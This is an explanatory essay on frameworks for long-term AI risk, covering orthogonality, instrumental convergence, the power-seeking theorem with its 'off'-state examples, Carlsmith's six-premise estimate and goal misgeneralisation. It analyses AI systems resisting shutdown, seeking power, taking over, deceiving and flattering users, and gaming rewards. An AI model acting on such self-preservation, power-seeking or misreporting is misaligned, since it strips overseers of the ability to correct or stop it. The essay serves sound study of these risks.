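# Frameworks for long-term AI risk and how they relate AI goals to human interests

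## What does a framework for AI risk have to explain?

Long-term AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence could do lasting harm to humanity. Researchers who take this possibility seriously disagree about how it would happen. Some describe a machine that pursues a goal of its own and overrides anyone who gets in its way. Others describe companies, governments and armies that hand their work to software, each for sensible reasons, until people can no longer control the result. Each account is a framework, a simplified model of where the danger comes from, which researchers use to decide what to study and what to prevent.

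The harm at issue is usually called existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in applying the term to human extinction and to any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The second category includes futures in which everyone survives but people have permanently lost their influence over what happens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the term more broadly to cover "Earth-originating intelligent life" and not only humanity, which makes it less clear whether a future in which machines flourish and people do not would be a catastrophe.

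The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh separates four uses: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, the event's probability, and that probability multiplied by the event's cost. In the last sense, a medical chatbot that gives wrong advice in 1 per cent of consultations, with liability claims averaging $500,000 per error, carries a risk of $5,000 per consultation. Frameworks mostly describe causes. Some also include a probability, but two people can assign catastrophe the same probability and expect quite different events.

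### Early history

The idea that machines could take control from people is older than the computer. *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler printed in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, proposed that people were building their own successors. Butler expected machines to treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, without any war, because they would need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them, and so "our interests are inseparable from theirs". Control would still pass to the machines as more people spent their lives tending them. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of it. Alan Turing returned to the idea in a lecture to a Manchester society, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951). *AI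 Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing's conclusion that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

Neither man said much about what the machines would be trying to do, but the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) did, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He had watched draughts-playing programs learn to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he worried about machines that act too fast for anyone to interrupt. With such a machine, he wrote, people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The statistician I. J. Good (1959) had taken a similar view in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He argued that a machine good enough to design a better machine would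 set off an "explosion" of improvement, and that the important thing would be to give it the aim of serving human beings. Good (1966) later turned this into the best-known passage in the early literature, where he wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote the passage often leave out that condition, as an article in Gizmodo points out.

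For the next few decades, it was mostly novelists and a few essayists who wrote about the subject. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, dates the change to the 2000s, when writers began using decision theory to model AI systems as rational agents that act to maximise expected value. This approach influenced the field for a long time. It offered a precise way to describe one agent with one goal, but was much less useful for describing a society full of machines.

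### Threat models

Until recently, many people worked on AI safety without writing down the catastrophe they hoped to prevent. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, argued that they should. The abstract of his talk *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup* defines a threat model as, roughly, a story of how today's world could reach an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Researchers can then judge a piece of work by whether it makes that story less likely to come true.

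In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides a threat model into two parts, a development model and a risk model. The development model explains how people build a powerful AI system, which he calls AGI (artificial general intelligence) and deliberately leaves vague. The risk model explains how that system leads to catastrophe. His slides show what goes wrong when either part is missing.

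One framework models AI as a utility maximiser, an idealised agent that scores every possible outcome and picks the plan with the highest expected score. The risk is fairly clear, because for almost any scoring rule, good plans involve gaining power, staying in operation and collecting resources. Developers could respond by building a system that optimises only mildly, penalising it for large side effects, or having it learn the scoring rule from human behaviour. But the framework doesn't explain why anyone would end up building a utility maximiser, so we can't use it to estimate how likely the danger is or be sure that the remedies would apply to real systems.

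Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward, and language models, which learn to predict text, are both plausible routes to powerful AI. But a researcher who knows only how such a system is built doesn't know what to fix, because nobody has said what it would do wrong.

Shah's own candidate covers both how AGI is developed and how it becomes dangerous. Developers train neural networks on a wide range of tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. When the world changes, for instance through a pandemic, the system adapts and continues to have a large effect, but it no longer does what people want. Researchers working from this account would train on the right objective, inspect the network to see which concepts it has learned, search for situations in which it generalises badly, and have it fall back on a safe policy when conditions look unfamiliar.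 Shah thought the development half more likely than not. He also conceded that the field did not yet have compelling examples of models that cover both halves, which presumably applies to his own. He asked that both halves refer to the same kind of AGI, since otherwise an author can show that language models are on their way and then argue for the danger using an idealised maximiser.

*Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey by DeepMind researchers, applied this split to the main accounts of misaligned AI then in circulation. One was Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which breaks the argument into six claims and multiplies their probabilities to reach about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. The reviewers liked the breakdown but objected that the report had no development model, meaning an account of how the dangerous systems would come about. They also said it gave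 little support for its 65 per cent estimate for the first claim and made it hard to find concrete research questions. They gave Ajeya Cotra's account more credit for its development model, because it specifies a training method, a racing company and a careless safety effort before it describes any harm. But they suspected that the training method might be an unnecessary detail, since any process that yields a competent, creative planner would pose much the same threat. They were also judging each account by how useful it was for choosing alignment research, which is a narrower test than whether it is true.

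Companies now face a similar demand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI developers on whether they have a risk model for each danger they identify and whether they publish it. One company scored 50 per cent because it had published a list of threat scenarios, but the graders also wanted the causal pathways and the risk models it had considered and set aside.

Shah's scheme fits most easily when the question is what a single, identifiable system will do next. If the harm comes from thousands of systems in use at once, the development half of the scheme has to cover not just training but also why firms adopt the systems, why their competitors follow, and what people stop doing for themselves.

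### Goals, intentions, wishes and interests

When people talk about what an AI system "wants", they often conflate the system's goal, its designers' intention, its user's wishes, and the interests of people in general, though all four can differ even in an ordinary case.

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a writing assistant for twenty glowing reviews of his own restaurant, in different voices, that will get past the review site's filters. The company that built the assistant intended it to give honest help with prose. The assistant's goal matches neither the company's intention nor the owner's wish. People rated its answers during training, and it learned to produce whatever earns the reader's approval. So it writes the reviews and tells the owner they are excellent, without mentioning that they all share a phrase the filters will catch. Human interests differ from all three, because diners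 and honest restaurants nearby need reviews that people can trust.

*Threat Model Literature Review* summarises an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that a model trained on human approval might withhold information or play down evidence of its mistakes. Ngo defines a trained system's goal as an internal representation of an outcome that the system reliably rates as valuable by its own learned standard, which may differ from the standard its developers used to reward it. He contrasts this with a system that only follows heuristics, going from situation to action without representing outcomes. An assistant that flatters out of habit and one that pursues approval as a goal could look identical in ordinary use. They might behave differently in a new situation, where only the second would find new ways to win approval.

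A system that pursues a goal its designers or users did not intend is usually called misaligned. The restaurant case involves misalignment, but correcting it would not necessarily help diners. An assistant that served the owner faithfully would write reviews that got through the filter, leaving diners worse off than before. One that followed the company's intention would refuse him, which is better for diners, but only because this company's intention happened to be decent.

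Human interests are not one settled thing either, since an AI's owner is also human and may want something different from other people. Most frameworks still treat humanity as a single party. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this simplification openly when he used one human and one machine to model the whole relationship between people and AI. In *TASRA*, a later classification of large-scale AI risks, Critch and Russell (2023) argue that this model is not enough, because serious harm can also come from interactions among many systems and from the misuse of systems that are otherwise aligned.

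### Three questions for comparing frameworks

A framework for AI risk has to explain what has the goals. It may be one AI system, as in the tradition that runs from Good to the utility maximiser, or many systems with different owners. It may be an institution, such as the automated companies Critch and Russell imagine, whose objectives are a blend of profit, size, market share and status, learned by imitating human executives. Or the harm may not correspond to any goal in the system. Critch and Russell's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from various companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. Each program presumably had an objective, but none had the objective of crashing the market.

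A framework has to explain how an AI's goals relate to human interests. The two may be independent. The orthogonality thesis allows this, since it holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. The goals may instead be a flawed copy of human interests. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His graver example was a machine that learns military strategy from war games and finds a way to win on points at the cost of national survival. Goals may also be partly shared, as Butler supposed when he described machines and people as dependent on each other. Or the relation may not matter, because the damage comes from how the parts of a system fit together and would follow from a wide range of goals,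 including harmless ones.

Finally, a framework has to explain why the gap between AI goals and human interests would lead to harm that nobody corrects. This is where frameworks are easiest to fault. Goals often diverge from interests, as they do between employers and staff or between a tax code and its purpose, but people usually notice and make repairs. The bottle manufacturer loses his business, and the matter ends there. After the flash crash, people stepped in and reversed the damage. The gap alone is therefore only a reason to expect a nuisance, and a framework needs some further mechanism to explain how it would become a catastrophe.

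Wiener argued that people may react too slowly to stop a machine. Like a driver who hits a wall before he can brake, someone who cannot follow what a machine is doing may not know that it needs turning off until it is too late. In a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser excerpts, Good supposed that the machine would influence the people who could switch it off. It could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Later writers generalised the point as instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different final goals have similar reasons to keep running and to acquire resources. Critch and Russell add that once automated industries supply people's basic needs, shutting them down could cause famine, and everyone has to agree on when to do it.

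### Agentic conflict and systemic failure

Answers to the three questions tend to cluster into two kinds of description. Agentic conflict describes AI systems that pursue goals opposed to human interests and defeat attempts to stop them. Systemic failure describes interactions, incentives and institutions that together produce an outcome no single agent intended. Neither description requires AI to feel ill will toward humans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a failure-mode analysis, says that whether AI will hate humanity is the wrong question.

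Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, a catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost trust in government weaken a society's resilience until a further, perhaps modest, shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She calls the first the conventional view and argues that the second should be considered alongside it.

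Her distinction concerns how events unfold, while the distinction between conflict and systemic failure concerns their source, so the two do not match exactly. Good's machine opposes its operators but takes over in small steps. The automated companies that Critch and Russell imagine gain power gradually through ordinary competition, but their story can end in military conflict between those companies and humanity. By that stage, an observer could describe the same company either as an agent with its own goals or as a bundle of incentives that no one can change.

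## Why might an AI's goals conflict with human interests at all?

An AI's goals can conflict with human interests even if they have nothing to do with people. Kasirzadeh retells two thought experiments that illustrate this. In Bostrom's, a superintelligent system tries to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain material for more paperclips. In the other, which originated with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a system takes over the Earth's resources to build computers that can help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In both cases, people are an obstacle to the system's goal and hold resources it could use.

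In this model an AI's goals are independent of human interests, and conflict comes from competition for resources and control. The model also explains why nobody would repair the damage, since an agent that would fail at its goal if people intervened has a reason to stop them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist cleanup.

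### Any goal, similar means

Two claims support the model, and the usual wording of both comes from Bostrom. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which he stated cautiously in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with any final goal, meaning anything an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing. It wouldn't start trying to win, or to relieve poverty, even if it learned what people mean by the word "good".

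But the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and Carlsmith notes, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, that intelligence and particular goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for defending the modest claim and then using it as if it showed how likely hostile AI is. The criticism is fair, since a company that trains a coding assistant does not choose the assistant's goals at random.

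The second claim, instrumental convergence, began with Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes its opening example, a robot that plays chess. Omohundro argued that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to do so. He called such drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

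Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, starts from Bostrom's 2012 statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom claims that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. To illustrate the first two, a machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi will compute fewer of them if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal. Carlsmith and others add power to the list.

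Orthogonality allows an AI's final goal to be something people do not care about, and instrumental convergence gives the AI reasons to act against people anyway. Neither thesis shows that anyone will build a system with such a goal, or how far the system would go. Bostrom was fairly careful about this, writing of "the outlines of an argument" that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence.

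### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for superintelligent AI being an existential risk is invalid because its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In their view, a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to an end that something else has fixed.

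One argument is that a system able to outmanoeuvre people in every field could also question whether its task was worth doing. A system unable to do so might be too narrow to escape human control.

Still, a system could reflect on a goal without giving it up. A paperclip maximiser could ask whether paperclips matter, but it would have to answer by some standard, perhaps the one it already had. The objection is reassuring only if reflection would change what the system pursues in a way that suits people. Carlsmith thinks the rightness of a goal is a bad reason to expect intelligent systems to converge on it. He finds other possible reasons for convergence, such as the advantages of cooperating with other agents, harder to assess. His own argument avoids the ambiguity of "intelligence" by not using the word in any premise. It requires systems that plan, are good at certain tasks and understand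 what they could do with power, whether or not they can also reflect on their goals.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in prose, whereas Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) sought a mathematical proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each move from one state to another. A reward function R gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy is the one that collects the most reward after discounting.

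They define the power of a state as the average of how well an optimal agent could do from there across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that any policy could collect starting from state s. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and had no choice about that reward, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

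Suppose an agent has two choices. One leads to a single end state, "off", and the other leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three end states, A, B and C. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it enters. It maximizes its average reward over the long run, so only the end state matters. If the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each end state is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are reached through the junction, so the optimal agent avoids "off" with probability 3/4.

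POWER is also higher at the junction than at "off". If the distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, "off" has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. (This matches the 3/4 probability that the agent avoids "off" only because the distribution is uniform. That probability would be the same for any continuous distribution, but POWER depends on which distribution is used.) With 99 end states behind the junction, the agent would avoid "off" in 99 cases out of 100.

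The general result does not need random rewards. Take one fixed reward function that gives the four end states 10, 3, 2 and 1. These values can be assigned to the states in 24 ways. The 10 goes to "off" in 6 of them and to a state behind the junction in the other 18. Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions in this way. They take any reward function, consider every rearrangement of its values over the states, and count how many favour each choice. Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, then at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If the larger set also contains outcomes outside that copy that could be optimal, then strictly more rearrangements favour the larger set for at least some reward functions.

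"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" argues that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. Models of an AI's environment often represent shutdown as a single end state with no exit, while an AI that keeps running can usually reach many other states. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who meets a ghost ends up in one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of lasting patterns of play. Survival is therefore optimal under most ways of scoring the game, including many that have nothing to do with the real score.

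### What the theorem assumes

The result covers optimal policies, but Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent sees only part of its situation. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but that is a conjecture. The result also requires the agent to give enough weight to future rewards. In the example above, an agent with γ equal to 0 considers only the next state, so it will choose "off" half the time if the junction's reward comes from the same distribution as the others.

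A more serious problem is that the theorem gives every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight, although developers are not equally likely to choose each one. If they put the 10 on "off", the optimal agent switches itself off. This is consistent with the theorem, because it is one of the 6 arrangements out of 24 in which the agent does so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but answer that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking. That could well be true, but it is a claim about engineering difficulty that they do not prove.

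The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. If A, B and C were one state, the figure of 3/4 would fall to 1/2. Seeking more power in this sense is also not always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, yet north is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. POWER is an average, so a few very good outcomes can raise it even when the other route is optimal for most reward functions.

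Trained systems also differ from the model because training adjusts a neural network's behaviour rather than computing the best policy for a given reward function. The goal the network learns, if it learns one, may not be the reward. Later work has tried to address this difference. According to Clark's summary, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many decision rules that are not optimal, and Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent which learns some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent such a goal.

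Turner and colleagues' model contains no people. They write that they do not yet formally understand when policies that seek POWER would take it from others, and that they have not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power.

### Useful to have or rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The first, that power would be useful to have, is nearly true by definition, on some definitions. The second, that an agent will pursue power, depends on costs, risks and alternatives. In an example like Gallow's, most people could do more of what they want if someone gave them a billion dollars, but few try to become billionaires because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failing. Some people reply that the costs would be low for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't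 want, so the reply makes an assumption about what the superintelligence wants, which the orthogonality thesis was meant to warn us against.

He then tests the second half directly. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants Bostrom that Sia has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He asks whether, when she faces n options, there is any kind of option she would choose with a probability higher than 1/n. One can easily find single desires that favour none of the items on Bostrom's list. If all Sia wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop new technology only delays the milk. But such examples don't settle the question, which is about probabilities across all possible desires.

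Gallow finds that Sia, a hypothetical superintelligent AI with randomly selected desires, is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, options that keep her desires as they are, and options that give her more choices later on. He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources.

The third of these biases resembles Turner and colleagues' theorem, but Gallow denies that having more choices later is the same as having power in the ordinary sense. When readers pressed him on an early draft, he wrote that two of the biases conflict. More of the possible plans include an early step that opens up choices, which favours seeking power, but such plans also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given decision.

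Clark replies that the case for self-preservation doesn't depend on a random draw. If a goal takes time to achieve, switching the agent off before it finishes makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. That seems right, and Gallow's result doesn't refute it. Clark restricts the claim to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no benefit in being corrected. He also concedes that the argument identifies an incentive but doesn't predict behavior, because it doesn't establish how strong the incentive is compared with everything else the agent values. This is fairly close to Gallow's distinction between what is useful to an agent and what the agent will pursue.

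Some critics would reject even what Gallow accepts. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic difficulty that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. It doubts that existing philosophical accounts will support the dangerous version of his thesis.

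*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in the claim that agents converge on pursuing power, but that the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power until we know what the agent wants. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. These are also the most dangerous agents, so the claim is hard to set aside.

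Both sides assume that an AI's goals are drawn at random, though Gallow does so only for the sake of argument. But developers select for particular behaviour. If training makes some goals much more likely than others, we cannot use his calculations or the figure of 3/4 to estimate how likely a real system is to seek power.

### How much power?

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis, even if both halves are true, is too weak to predict a catastrophe, because an agent might pursue power only to a modest degree. He draws a comparison with people, most of whom want money and will work for it. Few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, and fewer still want to rule the world. To predict a catastrophe, he says, we need a third claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this claim Catastrophic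 Goal Pursuit.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier working paper, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad concludes that the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In the worked example, an agent that prefers three end states to one keeps its options open, but the example does not show what the agent would do to people to keep those options open.

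Supporters usually get from the weaker claim to the stronger one by arguing that a misaligned AI would go further than people do, because it would lack the other values that hold people back. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the system gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or values something else so much that it outweighs everything. He accepts that developers sometimes reward the wrong thing and that goals can carry over badly to new situations, but says that no known example comes close to the required degree of misalignment, and that many examples come from very simple systems.

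Thorstad also tested a scenario of Russell's, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run trials. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a chat answer can show that the model recognises those reasons but not how much weight a system would give them while carrying out a long plan of its own.

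Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks for an argument that misalignment would be extreme. The bank robbery comparison works because most people have other strong values, and whether a trained system would have such values depends on how it was trained. Carlsmith partly agrees, since he allows that developers might remove a system's tendency to harm people directly while leaving it willing to seek power in milder ways. Experiments haven't settled the matter. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) conclude that the evidence from systems available up to mid-2025 makes loss of control "weakly plausible" and does not refute the theoretical case.

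### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's chain of six claims about the period up to 2070 concerns what he calls APS systems. These systems have advanced capabilities, meaning they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they are strategically aware, meaning they understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would let them do. He deliberately did not assume that such systems maximise a utility function.

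| Premise | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
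| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The layout helps show which premises critics dispute. Thorstad's criticism applies to the third and fourth premises, which rely on instrumental convergence. Someone who thinks intelligent systems will come to share good goals should object to the sixth, since they might expect the AI systems in charge to create a good future.

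Carlsmith doubted the third and fifth premises most. On the third, he thought that training hard against any visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would catch many problems early. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of everyone permanently losing power. People would also respond, just as countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after nuclear accidents and societies have largely avoided human cloning.

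He described the total as unstable. It ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he used low and high estimates for each premise. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate was now above 10 per cent. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises, so a reader can't tell which of them he had changed his mind about.

Carlsmith refers readers to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls multiplying stages like this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". One worry is that adding stages lowers the result. Someone reluctant to go above 80 per cent on any premise will get at most 26 per cent from six premises and 11 per cent from ten, whatever the subject. Another is that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The estimate for the fifth premise assumes that AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and someone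 living in that world might put the chance of worse to come well above 40 per cent. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

Carlsmith accepts the last point and treats his figure as a lower bound, to which he would add perhaps one or two percentage points. He replies to the other points that an argument with few steps can leave necessary steps unstated. He also tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gives about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, as he more or less admits, because he chose the numbers with the longer version already in mind.

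### Yudkowsky and Soares

The strongest recent version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They claim that building a superintelligence with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth, no matter who built it or why. Yudkowsky said much the same in 2023. Gallow quotes him as calling everyone's death the obvious result, not "some remote chance."

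Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers in a network until it performs well, rather than by writing goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the preferences this produces will only loosely match what the engineers intended. In their account, a superintelligence would pursue those preferences with great skill, and people would be useful in few of the futures it might prefer. People would also be competing with it for energy and materials, and they would lose without getting a second attempt.

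Yudkowsky and Soares's argument draws on both orthogonality and instrumental convergence, but its conclusion is far more confident than either could justify alone. Gallow concluded that the biases he found when assessing Bostrom's argument "at best weakly support" the view that catastrophe is likely, even after granting that the AI's desires would be random. Yudkowsky and Soares could defend their conclusion in two ways. First, they expect an AI so much more capable than humanity that absolute power would be within its reach, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds instrumental convergence most informative in that case. Second, they explain why training would miss its target, so they do not have to assume that the AI's desires are random. To answer Thorstad, they still need to give a reason to think that training would miss by enough to support their conclusion.

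Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Carlsmith about whether people would have time to correct their mistakes. He expected a good number of warning shots before any very large failure, and thought they might lead to recalls, new laws or international bans. He allowed that these responses could fail if capabilities rose very quickly, for instance because AI systems were doing most of the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think that lessons from weaker systems would not carry over to the first one strong enough to win. If they are right, Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the fifth premise is much too low.

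## How can an AI built to serve people end up harming them?

Companies train an AI system to do something that somebody wants done, so its goal is usually connected to what people want, even if it is a poor copy. Researchers often describe the relationship between people and such a system as delegation. Wiener's bottle factory did what its owner asked, but the request left out nearly everything else he cared about. Harm comes from the difference between what people want and the version of it that the machine pursues, even if the machine has no prior reason to oppose anyone.

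### Principals and agents

Economists study delegation between people as the principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent to do something, which can go wrong when their interests differ and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does. For example, a financial adviser who earns commission may put a client's money into whatever pays the adviser best, and the client can't easily tell whether poor returns come from bad advice or a bad market. Economists call what the adviser gains this way an agency rent.

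A human adviser may have interests that conflict with the client's. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an artificial agent has no such inherent conflict with the person it works for. Misalignment arises because nobody can write a reward function that encourages the right behaviour in every situation. A closer parallel is what economists call an incomplete contract, one that does not cover every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) develops this parallel and counts an AI as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. By that standard almost every system in use is slightly misaligned, so the definition doesn't distinguish the dangerous gaps from the rest.

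The claim that artificial agents have no interests of their own is harder to defend now than it was in 2016. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites recent evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and will deceive people or other agents. If this is right, the harm an AI does is more like the harm done by a dishonest employee than the harm caused by a badly drafted contract.

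The economist Robin Hanson thinks research on human agents should make people less worried about AI. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which automated systems gradually gain influence at people's expense. Hanson lists what makes delegation harder, including hidden information, noisy outcomes and agents who can easily coordinate, but he doesn't include greater intelligence. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still predict only modest losses.

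In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that existing models do little to settle the dispute. The models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, their results are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions, and most assume that someone can enforce the contract. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario needs only ordinary agency rents. The main loss comes later, when AI systems use the influence they have built up, and principal-agent models do not cover what agents do with their gains. Hanson replied that the burden of argument still lies with anyone who thinks the AI case is radically different. He has a point about intelligence, but a perfectly rational agent in these models can't rewrite its contract or overpower its principal, which are the abilities that worry people about advanced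 AI.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

An AI system can end up with goals that differ from its designers' aims, either because they rewarded the wrong thing or because it learned the wrong goal from correct rewards. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) call the first case specification gaming, in which the system exploits a poor choice of reward. In the second, goal misgeneralisation, the feedback during training is correct, but the system competently pursues a different goal when its situation changes.

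Content recommendation is a familiar example of a poorly chosen reward. Websites rank videos and articles by engagement measures such as clicks, because these are easy to count. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) write in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that the gap between such measures and what people value, such as truthfulness or time well spent, contributes to clickbait, misinformation and addiction. They cite other work for this claim and do not measure the effect themselves. The feedback is wrong by DeepMind's test, because a click on a misleading headline earns the same credit as a click on an honest one.

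*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of goal misgeneralisation that nobody had designed. Researchers trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world in the correct order, which varied. The agent gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, it shared the world with an "expert" bot that always visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert, skilfully avoiding obstacles but repeatedly losing reward, even though it could observe the losses.

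The agent that followed the anti-expert scored well below zero because it still had its skills but used them for the wrong goal. This was a worse result than a breakdown. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, and an agent that does nothing or moves at random scores about 0 or 1.

Ngo uses "goal" to mean something the system represents internally. Shah, Varma and colleagues use the word more loosely, requiring only that the system's behaviour look like a competent attempt at some task. This makes the idea easier to test, but it leaves open whether the agent had anything like an aim or just a habit of following.

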